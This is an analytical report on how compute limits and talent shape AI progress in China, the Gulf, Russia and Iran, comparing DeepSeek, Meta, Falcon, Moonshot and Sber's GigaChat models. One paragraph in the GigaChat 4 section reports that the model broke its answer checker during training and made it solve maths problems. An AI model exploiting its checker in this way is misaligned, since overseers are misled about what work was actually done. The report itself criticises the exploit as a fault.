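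In its papers, DeepSeek also credits several other methods. A mixture of experts wastes chips when it sends most tokens to a few sub-networks. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but the penalty slightly interferes with learning to predict text. For V3, DeepSeek instead adjusted each sub-network's chance of being picked, lowering it when that sub-network was overloaded. It also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, so that the model learns more from the same text.

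Another method reduces the hardware needed to run the model. For every token it has read, a Transformer normally stores two sets of numbers to use when generating later tokens. DeepSeek compresses them into one short list and reconstructs them when needed. V2 therefore needs 93.3% less memory for this than the earlier model and can generate text up to 5.76 times as fast. This also reduces the computing time needed for reinforcement learning, since a model spends much of that stage generating attempts.

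DeepSeek says it never had to go back to a saved copy of V3 during training. Meta's engineers repeatedly had to restart OPT-175B's training by hand, though it ran on half as many chips, so DeepSeek evidently had good engineers as well as good designs.

DeepSeek's savings are smaller than the widely quoted price of $6 million suggests. That figure counts only chip time for the final training run, at $2 per chip-hour. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of research compute. A similar share would put DeepSeek's total research compute at roughly $25–58 million. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates closer to half a billion dollars, which presumably include buying the chips. A state that can't rent chips would have to pay something like the larger sum.

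### The people behind DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston, writing for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, studied where DeepSeek had found its staff. They listed the 223 people credited as authors on its five main papers from January 2024 to February 2025 and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of them and employers or universities for 201.

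| Affiliation recorded in OpenAlex | Authors | Share of 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese institutions only | 111 | 55% |
| A Chinese institution at some point | 197 | 98% |
| A US institution at some point | 49 | 24% |
| A Chinese institution in 2025 | 171 | 85% |
| A US institution in 2025 | 15 | 7% |

Of the 49 with American experience, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. Nine had stayed for five years or more, and just three of those were still there.

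The study also disputes the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with novices. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each. The median author on OpenAI's o1 report had more citations (338) but a slightly lower h-index (6). The 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501 citations and an h-index of 10. These numbers show that DeepSeek hired capable academics, but not which company's staff had more experience of training large models, because an engineer who spent five years doing that at OpenAI may have published very little.

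The study's data on individual careers are less reliable than its totals. Its list of American institutions includes a children's hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and ORCID, the register of researchers. OpenAlex has probably merged some DeepSeek authors with other people of the same name, an easy mistake when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. It records several moves between China and the United States for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whose known career has been entirely in China. Such errors credit people with foreign experience they never had, so the true share of home-trained authors is probably above 55%. They may also inflate the citation counts.

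The V3 paper lists 148 authors for research and engineering, 30 for data labelling and 17 for business and compliance. Two others had mixed roles. The R1 paper names only 18 core contributors.

A country can evidently produce such a team without sending most of its members abroad, which is encouraging for Russia and Iran. But China has a far larger pool of graduates, and people there could learn from foreign companies without leaving the country. Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, did part of his doctorate at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Many Western technology companies closed their offices in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and few had ever opened one in Iran.

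### Meta before and after its hiring spree

In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would have computing power equal to almost 600,000 H100s by the end of the year, roughly 300 times what DeepSeek used for V3. But many developers found Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointing. The version that had ranked second on a popular site where users vote on answers turned out to be experimental, and the one Meta released ranked far lower. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, then postponed it.

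Meta's released Llama 4 models did not use much compute, so this is not a simple case of compute without skill. Llama 4 Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third less than DeepSeek-V3. Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and some 30 trillion tokens, would come to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If any model shows that Meta got too little from its chips, it is Behemoth, but outsiders never got to test it. Meta used many of its other chips to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

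Meta also had experience, having successfully trained Llama 3 a year earlier. It had lost some of its best people, including two of the original Llama researchers, who co-founded the French company Mistral. But an experienced team can still choose the wrong design or data for its next model, and the public record doesn't show which of these went wrong with Llama 4.

Zuckerberg responded by buying talent. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple. Newspapers reported that a few of the offers were worth more than $100 million each over several years.

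The group released its first model on April 8, 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. By September its fourth release, Muse Spark 1.3, ranked third on independent tester Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). A larger model, Muse Wonder Full, followed in October and tied for second place, as Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*.

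Meta's position looked weaker two weeks later, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its tests and based 60% of the index on private questions or answers. On the new index, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google the sixth. Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine tests, on knowledge work. The standard version, Muse Wonder, scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), compared with 58 for the leader in October. Meta had recovered to near the frontier, but how near depends heavily on which tests are used.

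The hiring probably helped a great deal, because the recruits knew how the leading companies trained their models. But Meta was also adding compute. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a 14-month "ground-up overhaul" and says the company trained the new models at a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Meta attributes the new models' better results on unfamiliar tasks to larger, stronger base models. The new people, new software and additional chips all arrived within 14 months, so comparing Meta before and after can't show how much each contributed.

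### What the United Arab Emirates bought

The United Arab Emirates is a closer comparison for a government. It had money and access to American chips but few AI researchers of its own. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The institute trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4.5 times as much as Meta's Llama 2 70B. On Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models, Falcon scored 68.7 and Llama 67.4.

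Falcon 180B was briefly the best open model in the world on that measure, an impressive result for a country with hardly any AI industry. But using 4.5 times the compute for one more point suggests that Meta's team was more efficient. (Returns to compute diminish, and a leaderboard is a crude measure, so the difference in skill may be smaller than it looks.)

The institute had gained much of its expertise from working with LightOn, a French company, and several of the people involved soon left. Guilherme Penedo, who led the work on Falcon's web text, joined Hugging Face and led the team behind FineWeb2. Three of his colleagues founded the company Adaptive ML. The Emirates kept the model, and presumably the code, but lost people who could have improved on it.

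Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, has tried to build something more permanent. Its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and it has opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley for researchers who don't want to move to the Gulf. Its K2 models are unrelated to the Chinese Kimi K2. The first, from 2024, had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 35% less compute than Llama 2 70B. K2's developers say it outperformed the Llama model, though they had the advantage of starting later, when more of the methods were public.

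In September 2025 the university presented K2 Think, built on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, as a rival to much larger reasoning models. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon objected that the published comparisons were unfair. A few months later the university released a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Recruited foreigners have therefore given the Emirates the ability to train models, but by the end of 2025 neither institution had caught up with the leading companies.

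### What a sanctioned state could copy

Meta and the Emirates both managed to buy talent, but Russia would have more trouble because legal and career risks keep foreign specialists away. The Russian state could find the $1 billion needed to pay ten people $100 million each if it made this a priority, but it could not remove those risks as easily. Iran has the same problem and less money. The Emirates could also let people work from California and rent chips from Amazon, which a sanctioned state program cannot do.

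DeepSeek offers more to copy. Its designs are public, and Sber has already borrowed from them for GigaChat. DeepSeek also kept a group of 31 people together across five papers in 13 months, and four of the core contributors to R1 had been core contributors to the company's coding model the year before. Keeping a team together costs little compared with hiring one, but it requires a government to leave productive researchers alone, protect them from conscription and give them enough chips to practise on.

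A sanctioned state could not easily repeat DeepSeek's early purchase of chips. Iran could not quickly produce 148 research and engineering staff as good as DeepSeek's, though it might find the few dozen people needed for a less ambitious model. Russia has more such people, but they work for several competing companies.

### Skilled teams that still need chips

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, shows that compute can limit how many users even a skilled developer can serve. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, approached the best American systems despite the company's comparatively limited resources. Within days, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the chips to serve them, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*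 (Shen, 2026).

Moonshot may have had more compute than outsiders thought. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused the company of using banned Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credits its own design improvements. If the accusations are true, K3 is weaker evidence that skill can replace chips.

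In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. If Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, people familiar with the company told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, could then slip to the middle of 2027. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) reports that Chinese chips could not fill the gap and that Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

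The expected delay gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot relies on chips abroad. If each new model takes a fixed amount of compute, doubling the time between releases means losing half the supply, and a longer wait means losing more. If each release brought the same improvement as before, doubling the interval would also halve the company's rate of progress, so it would fall further behind every year even with the same people and knowledge.

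This forecast comes from unnamed sources, and what it predicts has not fully happened. A company in Moonshot's position might also exaggerate the harm in the hope of getting help from Beijing. But Moonshot's actions fit the forecast. It has paid for chips abroad despite the legal and political risk, which it would hardly do if engineering could easily replace them. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

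Its rival Z.ai is a less clear case. Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One of Reuters' sources blamed this partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule only took effect on November 19, so it could delay the model further but probably didn't cause most of the delay so far. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times its size because of a new design. If that is even partly true, Z.ai's engineers have saved it a lot of hardware.

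The chip limit also restricts some goals much more than others. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports that the new rule applies above the equivalent of about 750 H100s in one data centre. At the 40% efficiency the Olmo team reached, 750 H100s would take a little over four months to supply the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A skilled team could therefore reproduce a leading open model of late 2024 without a licence, but it could not keep up with the best models of late 2026 that way.

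Recent scores show how far Chinese companies have made up for limited compute with skill. On the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi led every other model on one coding test, but it scored only 34% on scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. On the previous version of the index, the best open model was only 3 points behind the leader. The change of tests widened that gap to 12 points, so a forecaster relying on the old index would have thought that skill had made up for nearly all the missing compute.

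(V4.1 Flash presumably belongs to DeepSeek's cheaper line, so its score may understate what the company can do.)

### What a few chosen cases can prove

People write about DeepSeek and Llama 4 because the first did surprisingly well and the second surprisingly badly. Choosing cases this way exaggerates how much the differences between developers matter, including differences in luck. Dozens of Chinese companies trained language models with limited chips in 2023 and 2024, and most of them did not come near DeepSeek's results. A fair estimate of what a skilled team can do with few chips would have to include those companies.

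Luck alone can produce large differences in efficiency between two models. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, efficiency varied widely even among models from the same company. If that spread is roughly bell-shaped and two companies are equally skilled, a model picked at random from the first will look at least eleven times as efficient as one from the second about one time in eight. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 therefore proves little by itself. Stronger evidence of DeepSeek's skill is that it produced several efficient models in a row and published methods that explain their efficiency.

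A single case can still refute a general claim. Falcon 180B shows that a country can train a competitive open model without first having a large AI industry of its own, and DeepSeek shows that a company can get close to the frontier without American amounts of compute. Meta's experience with Llama 4 shows that owning a huge number of chips doesn't guarantee a good model. These cases don't show how many months a given shortage of experts would delay a program.

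The cases also include no developer short of both skilled people and chips, the combination that matters most here. DeepSeek and Moonshot had skilled people but a limited supply of chips, while Meta and the Emirates had chips and could pay for people. Russia and Iran are short of both. Moonshot's experience suggests that such a state could fix one shortage and still be held back by the other.

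## The models Russia and Iran have built

Sber, the Russian state-owned bank, is short of experienced people and chips but has trained large models. In November 2025 it released a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which it trained from scratch. *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, a description its engineers published under the name salute-developers, calls the model "inspired by DeepSeek V3", the Chinese model from December 2024. It uses the same kind of mixture of experts and the same compression of stored text, and it is also trained to predict several tokens ahead. The two models are almost the same size, so comparing them comes close to testing what happens when a Russian team follows a Chinese design.

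### The same recipe, eleven months later

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GigaChat 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| First release | December 2024 | November 2025 (preview) |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 702 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 36 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 14 trillion (reported) |
| Pretraining compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last row estimates training compute with the usual rule of 6 × active parameters × training tokens. This gives 6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion for GigaChat and 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek.

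The figure of 14 trillion tokens is the least certain number in the table. It comes from a listing in a software directory, SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, and Sber's descriptions of the model give no total. Antipov (2026) reports in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that Sber raised its pretraining target from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion for its newest model, GigaChat 4. If GigaChat 3 was also trained on only 11 trillion, its training took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 72% of DeepSeek's. That match is looser, but still close for two developers in different countries.

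Sber says it used about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, which would be 40% to 50% of the total. Generating that much text with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which the table doesn't include. Sber doesn't name the models that generated the text. If they were Chinese or American, GigaChat learned a good deal from foreign models even though it contains none of their parameters.

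The preview was not yet as good as DeepSeek's model. Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025) describes the preview's launch alongside a much smaller model. Sber later released GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, and its model card, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, gives scores for the preview, 3.1 Ultra, Sber's previous flagship and DeepSeek's March 2025 update to V3. The first row below averages the ten tests of knowledge, mathematics and code for which all four models have scores. The second is Sber's average from four sets of comparisons between chat answers.

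| | GigaChat 2 Max | GigaChat 3 preview | GigaChat 3.1 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tests | 59.7% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 66.6% |
| Chat comparisons | 59.1 | 43.6 | 81.6 | 74.4 |

The preview was a worse chatbot than Sber's previous flagship. Sber then nearly doubled the model's chat score by improving post-training. It added a stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, used the preview's mistakes as examples, and had other models check the training data. Sber had built a good base model by following DeepSeek's plan, but took longer to turn it into a good assistant.

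GigaChat 3.1's small lead on the ten tests comes almost entirely from T-Math, a mathematics test on which it scored 30% and DeepSeek's model scored 15%. Without T-Math, the two models are within half a point of each other. So some time after November, Sber matched a model that DeepSeek had released in March 2025.

### What the delay consists of

DeepSeek had published its methods, so Sber probably didn't spend those months rediscovering them. It spent some of the time on the training run itself. At 40% of peak speed, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s, which is three months with 1,000 chips or six months with 500. Christofari Neo, the more powerful of Sber's two supercomputers in the public rankings, has 792 of the older A100 chips and would have needed almost a year.

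Sber must have chips newer than the A100 by now, because it trained the next version, GigaChat 3.5, entirely in an eight-bit number format that the A100's circuits don't support. But Sber hasn't said how many newer chips it has or when they arrived, so outsiders can't tell how much of the eleven months went to waiting for chips, running them or learning how to use them.

Comparing training efficiency gives a rougher answer. If better methods reduce the compute needed threefold a year, a team that had kept up with the field could have matched DeepSeek-V3 in November 2025 with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sber used about two and a half times that, or twice that on the lower token count, so it trained about as efficiently as DeepSeek had a year earlier. Eleven months is a reasonable first guess at how long a published method takes to reach a large Russian model. The delay caused by missing know-how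 alone is shorter, because some of that time was spent running the chips.

Sber's later models provide a second rough estimate of its lag. In September 2025, DeepSeek published "sparse attention", which reduces the computation needed for long texts by having the model use only the most relevant earlier parts. Sber released its first flagship with this feature fourteen months later, in November 2026, though it may have preferred other designs in the meantime. Still, two delays of about a year look more like a constant lag than a growing one, and a constant lag is the milder of the two handicaps in the catch-up formula.

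### GigaChat 3.5 and the command line

Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). It is smaller than its predecessor, with 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active. If the figure of 11 trillion tokens refers to this version, pretraining took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than GigaChat 3 needed on either token count. Yet its base model beats the old one on most of the tests in Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, so Sber was evidently getting more out of its compute than it had eight months earlier.

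The card also shows the new base model ahead of DeepSeek's V3.2, by 72.3 to 71.5 on general tests and 71.9 to 65.6 on code. This lead is somewhat suspect because GigaChat is two points behind DeepSeek on MMLU but twelve points ahead on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam of the same type. That gap is odd for two models with similar knowledge, and training on many synthetic questions and answers could easily produce it.

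After post-training, the comparison is more mixed.

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 | GigaChat 3.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks at a command line) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| TAU2-bench (customer service with tools) | 41.9 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| MERA (Russian tests) | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |

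The gap on SWE-bench Verified is 11 of 500 problems, which could easily be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 2, GigaChat solved 12 of the 89 tasks and DeepSeek solved 26, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

Both columns show versions that answer without reasoning at length first. The comparison is fair, but it understates DeepSeek's ability. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 scores 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 46.4% on Terminal-Bench 2 when it reasons. Antipov gives 64.7% and 30.3% for GigaChat 3.5, presumably for its separate reasoning version. On those numbers, GigaChat is 8 points behind on SWE-bench, which tests bug fixing, and 16 behind on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, so reasoning did not narrow the Terminal-Bench gap.

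A good base model helps with fixing bugs, because this mostly requires recognising what is wrong in code the model can read. Working at a command line also requires trying things, reading error messages and recovering from mistakes over many steps, and web pages contain few examples of this. Developers teach these skills through reinforcement learning in practice environments. DeepSeek says it built over 1,800 such environments for V3.2 and spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pretraining. Sber could easily supply a tenth of the compute used in a 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP run. Building the environments is harder, because engineers have to design each kind of task, write programs that check the results and keep thousands of copies running.

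Sber was late to adopt "online" reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own fresh attempts. The model card for GigaChat 3.5 describes it as the main addition in that version, but DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning in V3 a year and a half earlier. Sber had already offered a reasoning mode in its chatbot, so its engineers had some experience. GigaChat 3.5 also did slightly better than DeepSeek at customer service, where the model calls a small set of known tools. Its weakness in mid-2026 was therefore in open-ended work on a computer rather than in agent tasks generally.

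### GigaChat 4 against the frontier

GigaChat's weakness on command-line tasks seemed to disappear within five months. On November 26, 2026, Sber released GigaChat 4, which has 708 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Sber reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 30.3% to 71.3%, ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1 at 61.8% and level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. On SWE-bench Verified, GigaChat 4 scored 80.9%.

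GigaChat 4 did much worse on other tests in the same report. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 23.9%, against 43.4% for DeepSeek V4.1. On DeepSWE, a test made up of long software projects, it scored 35.4%, against 74.3% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*). It is hard to explain how a model could be among the best on SWE-bench and half as good as a cheap rival on another programming test unless Sber had prepared it for SWE-bench. SWE-bench is old and very popular, so Sber's engineers had plenty of material to practise on. Some of the apparent catch-up is probably limited to particular tests.

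Faisal notes that Sber also did not compare GigaChat 4 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which are among the strongest open-weight models.

*Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026), a press text carried by Псковское агентство информации, reports as an achievement that during training GigaChat 4 broke the system meant to check its answers and got it to solve the mathematics problems instead. Leading developers have seen many similar cases, so this one suggests that Sber now does reinforcement learning on a serious scale. It is also a fault in the training setup, because a model that can exploit the checker is rewarded for work it hasn't done.

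With 20 trillion tokens, GigaChat 4's pretraining comes to 6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion, or 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about half the compute of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model and a twentieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level Grok-3 passed in February 2025.

One way to place the model against the frontier is to look up when American companies first reported similar scores.

| Test | GigaChat 4, November 2026 | Earlier American model | Gap |
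|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5: 80.9%, November 2025 | 12 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 71.3% | GPT-5.3-Codex: 77.3%, February 2026 | 9–10 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.9% | Grok 4, without tools: 25.4%, July 2025 | 16 months |

Each company runs these tests in its own way, so a difference of a month or two means little. The DeepSWE result suggests the gap is longer for big projects. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which clearly beat GigaChat 4 on DeepSWE, scored 32 on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, where the leader scored 58. GigaChat 4 ties with V4.1 Flash on Sber's general tasks and beats it at the command line, so it would probably score close to it on the index, far below the best models of late 2026. GigaChat 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 would score lower still.

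A gap of about a year is still shorter than a forecast based on compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer with 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP should take about 2.7 years to match a model that took 10²⁶. GigaChat 4 came out 21 months after Grok-3, and its scores on bug fixing and Humanity's Last Exam are above anything that leading companies had reported for such models when Grok-3 was released. For Sber to reach that level in 21 months, the compute needed must have fallen at least 5.6-fold a year. This calculation leaves out post-training and the compute used to make synthetic text, and test preparation inflates the result. But Sber clearly had more help than a threefold rate implies, from published designs, foreign open models it could learn from, and reasoning methods that need little extra pretraining.

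### Starting from Qwen

Other Russian companies have saved work by adapting Alibaba's open Qwen models. Yandex started from the weights of Qwen3-235B to build the model behind Alice, the assistant it relaunched in October 2025. T-Bank, an online bank, built its T-pro 2.0 on a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters, and the telecoms company MTS has used even smaller Qwen models.

Qwen3-235B has 22 billion active parameters, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. That took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly what Sber used for GigaChat 4. Alibaba released the weights in April 2025, so Yandex could download a model with as much pretraining for free, nineteen months before GigaChat 4.

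Adaptation costs very little in comparison. T-Bank continued training its model on about 40 billion tokens before the usual post-training. Alibaba had used 900 times as many. By the same rule, T-Bank's continued training took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 5,400 H100-hours at 40% efficiency, which would cost about $11,000 at $2 an hour. T-Bank also switched to a tokenizer with more Cyrillic, which makes the model cheaper to run in Russian.

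Yandex was able to pretrain a model itself, so it presumably used Qwen to save chips. It trained the 8-billion-parameter YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. For the larger Pro version of the same generation, it started from a Qwen 2.5 model whose pretraining had taken about five times as much compute. BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026) reports a warning from Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, that unequal access to computing power will make Russia fall behind.

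The Russian government gives developers a reason to take the expensive route anyway. The AI law of July 2026 sets out two official classes of model, "sovereign" and "national". Tserkovny (2026) reports in *Шадаев: весной 2027 года в России зарегистрируют как минимум две суверенные модели ИИ* that the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be on the register in spring 2027. Models in both classes are to have priority in education, healthcare, public administration and critical infrastructure.

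GigaChat is the obvious candidate for the sovereign class, since Sber controls every stage of its training. Models built on Qwen fit more naturally in the national class, which would also explain why Shadayev expects more models in that class. The priority gives Sber a protected market, whether or not its model is the best available. Private businesses can keep using foreign models, as many already do.

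Sber's route has an advantage for a state that worries about losing access to Chinese models. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, Yandex would have to resume pretraining large models after a break of a year or more, while Sber's team would have stayed in practice. Most of the time, though, Sber pays to reproduce what its competitors get for free.

### How large Russia says the lag is

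In November 2026 Shadayev said Russian models were six to eight months behind and blamed a shortage of chips. Such an estimate is meaningful only if we know which models are being compared, and Russian officials and companies don't all compare the same ones.

A month earlier, Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, told the state broadcaster Vesti that Russian models were about 6 months behind Chinese ones and perhaps 12 behind the best American ones (Feshchuk, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). The minister's range matches Frolov's figure for China. If Shadayev meant the frontier as a whole, his estimate of the lag was about half of Frolov's, and the test scores above support Frolov's. On those three tests, a model Sber released the day Tserkovny's report appeared was still 9 to 16 months behind American models.

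Both men describe the best Russian model at the time of its release. A ministry or factory will get it later, by which time the leading companies will have released several more models. Both men also choose the measure, which affects how large the gap looks. GigaChat 4 would look about a year behind on SWE-bench and a good deal further behind on DeepSWE.

Shadayev has also said that the basic functions of Russian models meet the market's expectations, according to Prime's *Глава Минцифры оценил базовый функционал российских ИИ-моделей* (2026). This more modest claim is probably fair. Most customers want a model that can summarise documents and answer questions in Russian. Sber reports that GigaChat 4 beat all its open-weight rivals in Russian conversation, scoring 86 points to Qwen 3.5's 82.

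### What holds Russia back

Nearly all Russian developers blame limited access to chips for the country's lag in AI, and Frolov calls it the main cause. Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in September that developing AI in Russia's present conditions was very difficult, and Krainov agreed with him, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). Sber's researchers had already named computing resources as the main limit on Russian models in *GigaChat Family* the year before.

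Sber's managers know more about their own projects than anyone else, but they also have reasons to blame a lack of chips. Sanctions are not their fault, and complaining about chips may bring help from the state, whereas complaining about weak engineers would reflect badly on whoever hired them. Russian organisations that use AI complain about hiring much more often than about computing infrastructure, though most don't train large models.

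Money isn't the constraint on Sber, which could afford a much larger model if it could get the chips. Experts put the cost of developing its largest model at 4–6 billion roubles, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). That is $49–73 million at November's exchange rate, and even the higher figure is less than half a percent of Sber's annual profit of more than 1.5 trillion roubles. At $2 per H100-hour, the final training run would have cost about $7 million, or 9 to 14% of the estimate, which is similar to the share at OpenAI and the Chinese companies.

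The compute gap is also large enough to explain the lag behind China. GigaChat 4 had half the pretraining compute of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. At a threefold yearly rate, a factor of two equals seven or eight months, slightly more than the six months Frolov admits to. At a tenfold rate, it would equal less than four months, and other causes would have to explain the rest of the lag.

But compute does not explain why Sber finished GigaChat 3 about a year after DeepSeek-V3. Sber had about as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, followed the same design and started with a public account of what worked. Slow or late chip deliveries could account for several of those months. Sber must have spent the rest on data collection, debugging and, above all, post-training, where it needed a second release to catch up and was late to adopt reinforcement learning.

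Lack of experience therefore seems to have delayed Russia by months, at least for models whose recipe somebody else has published. Despite emigration, Sber still had a team capable of a 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run, and that team has improved quickly since. Text was not an obstacle. Sber could draw on English, Chinese and synthetic text for most of what GigaChat needed to learn, and its lead in Russian suggests that it has enough Russian text.

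The effect of frontier experience is much harder to judge, because Russia has never had enough chips to train models at the frontier. A team that has run a few thousand chips has not necessarily learned how to run a hundred thousand. If sanctions ended and Sber bought twenty times the hardware, a lack of people who have worked at that scale might matter more than GigaChat's history suggests.

### Iran's national platform

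Iran has nothing comparable to GigaChat. The government's main project is a national AI platform, a set of models and services for companies, universities and ministries. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science and technology, presented a prototype in March 2025. Researchers from Sharif University helped build it, and the plan was to finish the platform in about a year.

The platform was supposed to keep working when Iran is cut off from the global internet. The authorities themselves shut down most access during the war with Israel in June 2025, so the worry is realistic. But each shutdown also cuts Iranian engineers off from the open models, code and manuals that a small program depends on most. Engineers can store copies of models in advance, but during a shutdown they can't download new fixes for the software that runs them.

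The war of 2026 damaged Iran's platform before there was much chance to evaluate it, and rebuilding was under way in June. A developer in Tehran can lose a building to war, which is a more serious setback than the month a developer in Moscow can lose to a bad random seed. The forecasting formulas can account for war damage only as a period in which the state makes no progress while the frontier advances. The damage may also have a lasting effect on the supply of talent, because engineers who were thinking of emigrating now have another reason to leave.

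### Persian models and their foreign bases

The Persian language models that Iranian developers have published are mostly small, and they are built on foreign weights. PersianMind, a University of Tehran model from early 2024, is based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Dorna, from the Iranian company Part, is based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and Maral is based on a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. All three base models are now several generations old, and an Iranian team starting today would more likely choose a Chinese model.

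PersianMind's developers added 10,000 Persian tokens to Llama's vocabulary and trained the model on nearly 2 billion tokens of Persian text. By the standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, this training took at most 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could complete in under three days. Training GigaChat 3 Ultra took about 36,000 times as much compute.

The shortage of Persian text can't have limited this project. The model was trained on two billion tokens, about 3% of the Persian text in FineWeb2, so a single pass through all of that text would have given it over thirty times as many. Persian text would limit only a team with far more chips than this one had.

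Public evidence on Iran's hardware is thin and mostly old. Simorgh, the supercomputer Iran unveiled in 2021, had a stated speed of 0.56 petaflops, about a twentieth that of Sber's Christofari Neo. Iran has probably acquired better chips since, but no Iranian developer has published a model that would have needed many of them.

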